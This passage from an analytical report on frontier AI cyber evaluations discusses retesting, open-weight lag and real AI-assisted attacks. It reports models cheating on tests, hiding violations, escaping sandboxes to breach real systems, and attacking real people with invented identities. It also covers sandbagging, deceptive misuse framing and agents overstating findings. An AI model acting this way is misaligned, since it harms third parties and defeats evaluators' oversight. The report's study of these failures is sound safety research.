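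If the first Mythos Preview checkpoint's true success rate on The Last Ones was 30%, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed with probability $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. That is slightly better than one attempt by a model that succeeds 60% of the time. On a network that doesn't react, an attacker could make up for having the older checkpoint by trying again.

Wei and colleagues used a model that was weak by 2026 standards, and their final test had only 36 easy puzzles, so the 40% figure should not be applied to frontier models. *Mastermind* (2026) works with harder material, documented vulnerabilities in real software. It trains a separate component to propose strategies and leaves the model that carries them out unchanged. With a system like this, a developer could truthfully report that its model had not changed since the test, even if the attacks built around it had become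 more effective.

Further training can improve some of a model's skills and weaken others. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a security model built on Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. The last stage of training raised its score on a test of classifying software weaknesses by 6 percentage points and lowered its score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4, though neither test involves attacking anything. AISI found similar unevenness between generations of frontier models. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection. A retest can therefore lower an estimate of a model's abilities as well as raise it.

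### Tools and access added after release

In October 2024 AISI listed changes that could alter a model's abilities after release. A developer might connect the model to web search or other software, lengthen its context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), or let customers train it further. Outsiders might release a better agent framework (a ready-made scaffold) or find a new way around the safeguards.

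OpenAI states in its *Safety overview* that GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". A test without those tools, such as AISI's offline runs on Zero Energy, would measure a lesser capability.

Few published figures isolate the effect of a single tool. The tool that let models condense their earlier work probably had a large effect, but AISI and Irregular could not separate its contribution from the model's own. For now, the argument for retesting a model when it gains a tool is based more on how tools work than on measured gains.

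### Would one thorough test with a safety margin be enough?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still argue that evaluators should test more thoroughly the first time, using a large budget and a good scaffold, and clear the model only if it still fell far short of the level of concern. Later improvements would then narrow the gap but not close it. In 2024 AISI published a template for a related "inability" argument, which is meant to show that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

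Suppose a model's time horizon in the test is $H$, and the developer would need stronger protections at a horizon of $T$. If later improvements multiply the horizon by $g_1, g_2, \ldots, g_n$, the original verdict survives as long as

$$H\cdot g_1 g_2\cdots g_n<T.$$

AISI found that one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours when its token budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. Against a hypothetical threshold of eight hours, the model has a twelvefold margin with the smaller budget but only a twofold margin with the larger one, and better scaffolds, tools and further training could reduce that further. A model that starts with a two-hour horizon has only a fourfold margin, so the sevenfold gain that AISI found at the frontier would carry it past the threshold. Multiplying gains in this way is crude because they can overlap. For instance, a better scaffold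 might reduce the need for extra tokens.

Testing at 50 million tokens from the start would include the effect of budget in $H$, so the margin would have less to cover. This works best for weaker models. METR (2026) observes that a single score is good enough when it barely changes with spending, but not when extra spending still raises it. Sonnet 4.5 comes close to the first case on The Last Ones, where its score levelled off at a low value despite a budget of 100 million tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues warn that a flat curve may reflect the test set-up and that another scaffold might do better. An assessment is most likely to stay valid if the model's score levels off well below the threshold under several scaffolds, and if the developer then keeps the same checkpoint and adds no important tools.

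The strongest models don't meet these conditions. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, every model was still improving at the cap, so the test could not measure the remaining margin. GPT-6 Astra has already reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, so it has no margin below that threshold, and its safety depends on whether its safeguards hold. A margin measured on one checkpoint is also weak evidence about a later one unless someone can put an upper limit on how much capability the extra training added.

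Evaluators could demand a much wider margin, but then developers would have to restrict models that are harmless and useful to defenders. Retesting looks cheap by comparison. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,600. Newer models may cost more to run, and cyber ranges and staff time would add to the cost, but the total would still be small for a developer or a government.

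Once people have downloaded the parameters of an open-weight model, the developer can warn defenders about a worrying retest but cannot reverse the release. It has to rely on the safety margin it left beforehand, which must cover every new scaffold, price cut and round of further training for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

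## How far can test results be trusted, and is it safe to run the tests?

Retesting a model costs roughly $10 an attempt, excluding the work of interpreting the result. That work is needed because a test can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. Running the test also carries risk. In the summer of 2026, models under cyber evaluation attacked real organisations.

### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

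AISI's cyber ranges have had no active defenders, so a model can succeed after 15 hours of noisy trial and error. A real company might have shut it out within the first hour.

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that even a perfectly realistic range would measure only part of the risk. Risk analysts identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and how much harm it will do. A cyber evaluation identifies a hazard and measures how reliably a model could carry it out, which is only part of estimating how often it will occur. That also depends on whether attackers adopt the model, which is likely if it saves them money, lets them reach more victims, requires less skill or helps them get past defences. The harm depends on who the attackers are, whether the attack is of a new kind, and how many people can attempt it who couldn't before.

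Their main example is phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to steal passwords or money. Language models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, yet the FBI's complaints centre detected no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses caused the drop, the difficulty of writing emails was probably not what had been limiting scammers.

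The phishing data covers only the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that slow adoption could also explain the data. Phishing is also an imperfect analogy for hacking, because a phishing email was already easy to write, whereas finding an unknown vulnerability is hard. A model that makes it easy removes a real obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's own experiment concerned a milder use of AI. They asked chat assistants 100 realistic technical questions, found that the assistants usually complied but were only moderately accurate, and judged the risk moderate. That result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which work unaided for hours.

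Later tests have addressed some of the criticism. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wanted evaluations to include economic measures, and AISI and Irregular now report what a run or a success costs. Targets have also become more realistic, most notably in Zero Energy, despite its flaws. Evaluators have made less progress on measuring whether models can avoid detection and how much they help an unskilled attacker.

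No capability test can show which tools criminals will choose, so that part of the criticism is still valid. Monitoring how models are used can show this, but only after attacks have begun. A capability score is therefore a poor forecast of the number of attacks next year, but a better guide to what defenders should prepare for.

### Why a low score proves little

When a model completes a task, evaluators know that it can do at least that much, which *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls a lower bound on capability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the evaluators may have given it too few tokens or a poor scaffold. A model that solves 60% of one set of tasks should solve about 60% of further tasks drawn from the same set, but nobody can say how it would do on a different kind of target.

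A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have more opportunity to sandbag if it could tell it was being tested. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent, OpenClaw, inside a sandbox, an isolated software environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

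This shows that an agent can learn a lot about its testers, but not that it would use that knowledge to deliberately underperform. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting such sandbagging. However, most of the misbehaviour it has documented in cyber tests involves models breaking rules to succeed.

### Testing on real systems

Many public cyber benchmarks are close to saturation, although Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that saturated benchmarks are still useful for tasks such as comparing smaller models or checking that a new version hasn't lost a skill. Many benchmarks also use already documented vulnerabilities, so part of the answer may be in a model's training data.

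Irregular supplies evaluations to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its paper *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a move from single tasks to multi-step scenarios, like AISI's move to cyber ranges. An alternative is to let models search for unknown vulnerabilities in live software. Finding one is strong evidence of skill, but it also depends on luck and the choice of target, and nobody can repeat the test once the flaw is public. A vulnerability may also be unusable in an attack, because the faulty code may never run in the software's normal setup.

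FrontierCyber tries to combine real targets with repeatable conditions. The model attacks an actual phone, router, database or online service with its normal defences switched on where the set-up allows. Irregular plants no vulnerability and gives no hint about where to look. It fixes the goal, such as reading a protected file, and the model's starting access, tools and budget. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden value that it can reach only by achieving the goal.

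Because nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, Irregular has to predict how hard it is. It bases the prediction on features such as the amount of earlier security work on the code, and sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite. It then checks the predictions against models' actual results. It also gives credit for partial progress. For example, a phone's web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are installed, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably found a way past the browser's restrictions, even if it never reaches the goal.

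Results from tests on real systems are hard to compare over time because the systems change. Companies repair vulnerabilities and publish details of old ones, so a challenge can become harder or easier between two tests. Irregular therefore compares models only if they ran on the same version of the benchmark at the same time. Evaluators would have to rerun older models alongside each new one to measure a trend. AISI's private ranges can stay fixed, so they suit long-term comparisons better until models saturate them too.

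FrontierCyber only partly solves the realism problem, because Irregular mentions penalties for triggering alarms only as a possible extension. A successful run can also produce a working attack on a product that people use, which gives evaluators a new duty to keep the attack secret while the manufacturer prepares a fix. Irregular says some early findings are going through this process. Its introductory post gives no scores, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the benchmark distinguishes between the leading models.

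### What cheating does to a score

A success is good evidence of a skill only if the model did the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. Without being prompted to cheat, models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target and probed the test software for the answer.

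AISI used another language model to read the full record of each run and flag violations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models, each of which made 475 runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

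The flagging model can miss violations, so AISI treats these rates as minimums. With 475 runs per model, chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview, but could easily produce the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found no link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and suspects that training details matter more.

These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. To see how they could affect a score, suppose a model solves 240 of 475 runs honestly and cheats in another 67, which is GPT-5.4's number. An evaluator who mistook every cheating run for a success would report 65%. Counting them all as failures would give 51%, and discarding them would give 59%. Discarding them overstates the model's ability if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. Counting them as failures may understate it, since the model might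 have found an honest solution without the shortcut. The fairest remedy is to close the shortcut and run the task again.

Undetected cheating inflates success rates more in small samples. If one of Mythos Preview's first three completions of The Last Ones had been an undetected cheat, its true success rate would have been 20% rather than 30%. AISI says it reviews transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated their results. It also says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

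A model that cheats on a hacking test by breaking into the scoring software has shown a real offensive ability, although not the one the evaluators set out to measure.

Evaluators can't rely on models to report their own cheating. When asked, the models did not consistently admit to it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the violation, and in some runs a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Evaluators therefore have to check the record of what the model did. AISI's study covered 2,375 runs, and a single run on a cyber range can use 100 million tokens. If evaluators test more often, this checking may limit them more than the price of the tokens does, and AISI worries that pressure to publish quickly will leave less time for it.

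One of AISI's cases created a security risk as well as a scoring problem. A misconfigured task was impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it used an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure systems.

### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models without their usual safeguards in an environment it intended to be sealed. The models got out to the internet and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other systems during security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes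 AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed a misconfigured test environment run by a third party.

OpenAI later described another case, in an evaluation involving Irregular. The instructions told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and GPT-5.6 Sol exploited a weakness in a real website. OpenAI said the model mistook the website for part of the simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests*.

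AISI's evaluators, by contrast, had deliberately given the models internet access to match the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a challenge on one of two ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a newer model than Mythos Preview, took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

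In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The activity went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff then contained it within about an hour.

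The incidents are relevant to the dispute about realism because evaluators had not built the targets. Models broke into Hugging Face, a working company. A human defender, which ranges lack, stopped the attack on the open-source project. There were too few of these accidents to estimate a success rate, but they make it hard to argue that these skills exist only in simulations.

### Did the model know its target was real?

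AISI returned to this question in October by giving Mythos 5 a summary of its actions up to the attack and letting it continue, sometimes after editing the summary to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the edits did not lower the rate of attacks. The model often agreed that attacking would be harmful but did it anyway, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated.

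Anthropic ran a similar analysis. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from a particular point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Because the replays began partway through a run that had already gone wrong, the 83% does not estimate how often Mythos 5 would attack in a fresh test. The comparison between models is more informative, and it fits AISI's view that training shapes such behaviour. It also means that a warning in the instructions is weak protection for some models.

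### Pauses and repairs

AISI stopped all related evaluations on 28 July and paused its highest-risk cyber work. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most evaluation activity could resume. With help from the NCSC, AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, and revised how it designs tests and their environments. The incident report had promised monitoring that could block actions as well as flag them, and extra checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

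Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks. CNA reports that before restarting the evaluations, Anthropic deployed a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also disabled live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

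OpenAI had another escape on 20 September, during training, and paused the training of its most advanced models. Training restarted on 1 October with a stored copy of web pages instead of live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation".

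Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that relying on detection after an incident "will not be enough", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The British government plans to amend its cyber security bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Near-miss reports would especially help evaluators, since several of them made similar configuration errors within months.

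The pauses stopped AISI's highest-risk testing for about two months, during which OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra. If evaluators recognize a new skill two months late because of such a gap, defenders lose two of the four to seven months they have before open-weight models catch up. An evaluator that neglects containment can therefore lose the early warning that frequent testing is supposed to provide.

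### Does more frequent testing raise the danger?

If nothing else changes, it does. Suppose evaluators make $n$ runs, a model attempts something out of scope in a fraction $a$ of them, and containment fails for a fraction $c$ of those attempts. The expected number of escapes is

$$n\cdot a\cdot c.$$

AISI's cheating study had about 260 runs with an attempted violation. If the study were repeated every month and containment failed in one in 1,000 of those runs, there would be about three escapes a year. If it failed in one in 10,000, there would be about one every three years. These failure rates are invented, and most cheating is far milder than an attempt to escape, but the example illustrates how better containment can outweigh a large increase in testing.

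The formula wrongly treats every run as an independent risk. A configuration error exposes all the runs that share it, and in AISI's runs, one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The danger therefore depends heavily on how often evaluators introduce a new environment or a more capable model. Repeating a test in an environment that has already contained a similar model should add less risk than the first run in a new one.

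Internet access makes the largest difference. AISI's incident occurred in its only evaluation without fine-grained network controls. Offline tests may understate what a model could do for a real attacker, but they can still reveal a great deal, since both Astra models solved Zero Energy offline. In simulations, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

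AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to misbehave. Misconfigurations made the task impossible in AISI's cheating case and made it look impossible in some of the July runs. But some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Checking that a task is solvable therefore removes one cause of misbehaviour, but it can't replace a barrier that works whatever the model tries.

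Containment that holds for one model may not hold for a more capable one. AISI admits that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. OpenAI now has its own agents search for ways out of its training environments. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026) reports the company's statement that the agents found no easy way to reach the internet without being detected by its monitors. They did find previously unknown vulnerabilities and ways to break out of virtual machines, the software that isolates one agent from another. Such searches are now part of OpenAI's safety case, a structured argument that an activity is safe, which the company uses to decide whether training and evaluation can go ahead. Other evaluators have the same reason to retest their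 containment before each stronger model arrives, because they are trying to measure how well models find flaws in software.

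## What must be watched besides the newest closed models?

Most of the results so far come from closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and control access. Attackers can also download open-weight models and use them without a developer's supervision, and they may prefer a cheap model to the most capable one. Evaluators therefore need to know how far open-weight models trail closed ones, and which models attackers actually use.

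### How AISI measured the open-weight lag

AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed ones by finding the closed model that scored about as well on the same tests and counting the months between the two releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* does this for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they were released. AISI tested both on 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and on The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range.

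| Open-weight model | Closest match on short tasks | Lag | Result on The Last Ones | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. This summary fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On The Last Ones, V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was already behind the frontier, so its lag on that test must be longer than seven months. AISI gives cyber ranges less weight because it has few of them. A model that stalls partway through a range may also be struggling to stay on course in a long task, rather than lacking a particular hacking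 skill.

AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably slightly underestimated the open models. The matches stayed the same when it used all 96 tasks in its suite and raised the token limit to 50 million.

The open models were also much cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. V4-Pro would therefore rank ahead of Opus 4.5 on those tasks under the cost measure that Rodriguez and colleagues propose.

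A lag in months is a poor guide to the gap in ability. If the frontier's time horizon doubles every $D$ months, a model that is $L$ months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}.$$

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, open models that lag by 6 to 10 months are behind by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4, and those that lag by 4 to 7 months are behind by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. If the doubling time fell to 2.5 months, a five-month lag would put them behind by a factor of 4. Open models can therefore stay the same number of months behind while falling further behind in ability. The lag also depends on the task. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months across tasks of all kinds.

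### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights (its parameters) by 27 July. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together, using The Last Ones and ExploitBench. ExploitBench is a public benchmark that gives a model known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far the model gets towards a working exploit. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

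These are the results in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, with the leading models' ExploitBench average from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| Arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
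| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. Its closest match among AISI's earlier results is Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps and never finished. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so on this range Kimi K3 was about five months behind, which fits AISI's estimate. It was still far below the leading models because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised the best results so much in the spring.

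The comparison overstates the difference for an actual attacker. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment was also preliminary. Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the evaluators could run, so its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone.

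### Why does the NCSC say 4 to 6 months?

According to Help Net Security, Haigh of the NCSC wrote in December 2026 that open-weight models lag the frontier by 4 to 6 months, a figure he credited to "AISI reporting". As of 25 November, AISI's list of posts showed no public measurements of the cyber lag since July's.

Rounding may explain the difference, since the longest lag AISI measured for GLM-5.2 was "less than 7 months", or six full months. Haigh may also have had unpublished results, perhaps for newer open models. Either way, the ranges differ by less than the uncertainty in the tests.

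Haigh expects open models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean January to April 2027, and even a ten-month lag would mean July. It is less certain that the lag will hold after the recent jumps. AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag had held, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview's April results between August and November 2026. AISI's list of posts includes no test that would settle whether one did.

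### Why a release of weights cannot be undone

A developer can tighten a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model at any time. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for every user at short notice, after the US government restricted foreign access to them. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't tighten the safeguards on those copies or withdraw them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but anyone with the weights can often train the refusals away. AISI didn't need to retrain DeepSeek V4-Pro, because when the model refused a task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

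Open release also has benefits, which the developer has to weigh before releasing a model. Organisations can run the model without sending their data to anyone, and researchers can study how it works.

The case of ARTEX shows how little withdrawing an attack tool achieves. ARTEX is an open-source scaffold for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. It has no model of its own, so operators connect one of their choice. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that the developer removed it from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October 2026, after reports that attackers were using it, but that copies and a commercial version remained available. By late November, the security company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

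### What developers can see of real use

Until 2025, criminals and spies mostly used language models as assistants, for example to write phishing emails or translate. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a more automated campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025 and named GTG-1002. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published a report in November. The operators built a framework around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security tests. The model then did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations, from finding vulnerabilities to sorting stolen data, while people stepped in at a few decision points.

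The campaign broke into only a few of its targets. The model exaggerated some findings and invented others, so the operators had to check its work.

AISI did not see a model complete The Last Ones unaided until April 2026. The GTG-1002 operators didn't need a model that could, because they made the key decisions themselves and could gain from a few successful attacks even if most failed. Anthropic's own records showed the attackers' cover story and choice of victims, neither of which a capability test could have revealed. But without access to those records, outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimate of how much work the model did.

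Google and OpenAI also publish threat reports. Google's analysts catalogued the attempted uses that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed. The company has since disrupted the first campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a zero-day, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*. OpenAI's reports cover accounts that it has caught and banned. Each company chooses which cases to publish, and a rise in published cases may partly reflect better detection. McCarthy and Ramati (2026) report "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, though their employer, Wiz, sells protection against such attacks.

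Use of an open-weight model can sometimes be observed. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that contained plain-language instructions instead of ready-made malicious code. It sent them through Hugging Face to a hosted open-weight Qwen model, which turned them into commands, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE: Russian APT28's LameHug, a Pilot for Future AI Cyber-Attacks*. A company that hosts a model can inspect such requests, even if it did not develop the model.

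### Decoys

Decoy systems, or honeypots, can catch attackers whichever model they use. A decoy looks like a real service but has no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to break in is probably an attacker. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs MadPot, a network of tens of thousands of decoys.

Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* describes an intruder's attack on a decoy that offered tools for obtaining cloud passwords and running commands. The intruder asked for a list of the tools and used one to steal the planted passwords 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error and tried five ways of removing the fake data.

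AWS inferred from the intruder's speed and flexibility that it was an AI agent. A person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and would probably have made a typing mistake. A fixed script could have worked as fast, but it couldn't have used tools that its author had never seen. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed strategy. However, AWS has only moderate confidence that the agent was acting autonomously.

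AWS also found that attempts to exploit known vulnerabilities in widely used AI software rose from about 680,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). These figures count attacks on AI software by any kind of attacker, so they don't measure how much attacks carried out by AI have grown.

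Other MadPot decoys imitated services that provide access to language models. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that attackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing their working notes. Amazon used the notes to reconstruct a campaign that had run on ARTEX for about a month. The agents stole API keys, the codes that let software use a paid model, and used them to get more access to models. Stolen keys also make monitoring harder for developers, because an attacker's requests appear to come from a legitimate customer.

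Decoys mainly attract attackers who scan the internet for anything vulnerable. A group targeting a particular ministry may never touch a decoy.

### The attacks on Canada, the European Commission and Britain

Officials said that AI had played a part in three attacks on public bodies in late 2026, though some were more definite than others.

On 30 November the Canadian government said that unauthorised activity in its networks "appears to be the result of malicious cyber threat actors using AI-enabled tools", according to Khaleej Times' *Canada says it was targeted by 'AI-enabled' cyberattack* (2026). BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* reports that a breach of the government's export-permit system affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents.

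The European Commission said it had been dealing with an AI-assisted attack since 22 October. It shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said without qualification that AI tools had enabled an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that many of the department's online benefit services were still down on the fifth day and that the government had not said who was responsible.

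Canada didn't name an attacker either, and its statement didn't link its case to the other two. Infosecurity Magazine lists the Commission attack among reported uses of ARTEX, but WXXI News' account of the Commission's disclosure doesn't mention a particular tool. None of these accounts identifies the model or explains how investigators recognised its use, whereas AWS did explain this for its decoy. Outsiders therefore can't yet check the official assessment that AI was involved in the three attacks.

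Even if the assessment is right, the attackers may not have needed AI to get in. The Canadian government says that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities are well known, and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. That would naturally lead to more breaches. Many of the 16 incident-response, technology and insurance firms surveyed by Reuters said breach activity had risen by 30 to 100% in a year, according to BolNews' *Canada says hackers using AI tools breached government networks*. The 2023 phishing data showed no comparable rise. The survey can't show how much of the increase is due to AI, and some of the firms are paid to respond to breaches.

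### ARTEX and the limits of testing only the best models

An evaluator who tested only the leading models would have missed the ones used most by operators of ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework. The FBI warned on 13 November that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated the attacker-controlled installations that analysts had examined. The models were cheap and capable enough, and they had no observable guardrails when operators described the work as penetration testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

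The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX installations that had exposed their databases by mistake, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. Three of them were set up with American models. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that when the guardrails of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 interfered, the operator switched to more permissive Chinese models. Anthropic's safeguards had some effect, but its use monitoring would not have covered the operator after the switch. Ten operators careless enough to expose their databases may not be typical, although the FBI also reports that the Flash models are popular.

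ARTEX lets a few people attack a very large number of targets. According to Microsoft, it introduces no new attack techniques. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes two campaigns by Chinese groups. One used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. The other tried to get into more than 2,250 customer environments through the software company ConnectWise, and investigators found at least 162 compromised. The known success rates are roughly 5% and 7%, and the true rates may be higher.

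Small tests often miss success rates this low. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 60% of the time. An attacker using the same model against 200 targets would succeed ten times on average. The comparison is loose, because a range is one fixed target, while an attacker can move on to an easier one.

Observed use can mislead in the other direction, by overstating what agents achieved. In one cryptocurrency campaign that Check Point examined, ARTEX agents worked on 292 objectives with no further instructions from the operator. They produced 400,791 messages and 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes took a successful reply from a website's software as proof that they had stolen the money, and an analyst who relied on their records might have counted these as real thefts. In a cyber range, evaluators can check whether the agents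 reached their goal.

Evaluators could combine the two kinds of evidence by running the Flash models inside ARTEX on a cyber range. This would help separate the model's contribution from ARTEX's and from the weakness of the real targets. They could then run a stronger model in ARTEX to estimate what attackers would gain once an open-weight model of that strength is available.

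## When should a model be tested again?

Every new checkpoint, scaffold and price cut adds to the tests evaluators could run, such as running DeepSeek's Flash models inside ARTEX. Evaluators can't run them all continuously, so they need a rule for when to test again. They can test on a fixed schedule, test when something changes, or run cheap tests often and start an expensive one when the cheap ones show a change.

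### Going by the calendar

Testing at fixed intervals is the easiest rule to follow and to check, because nobody has to judge whether a change is important. Scheduled tests can also pick up changes the developer didn't make, such as a better scaffold released by outsiders.

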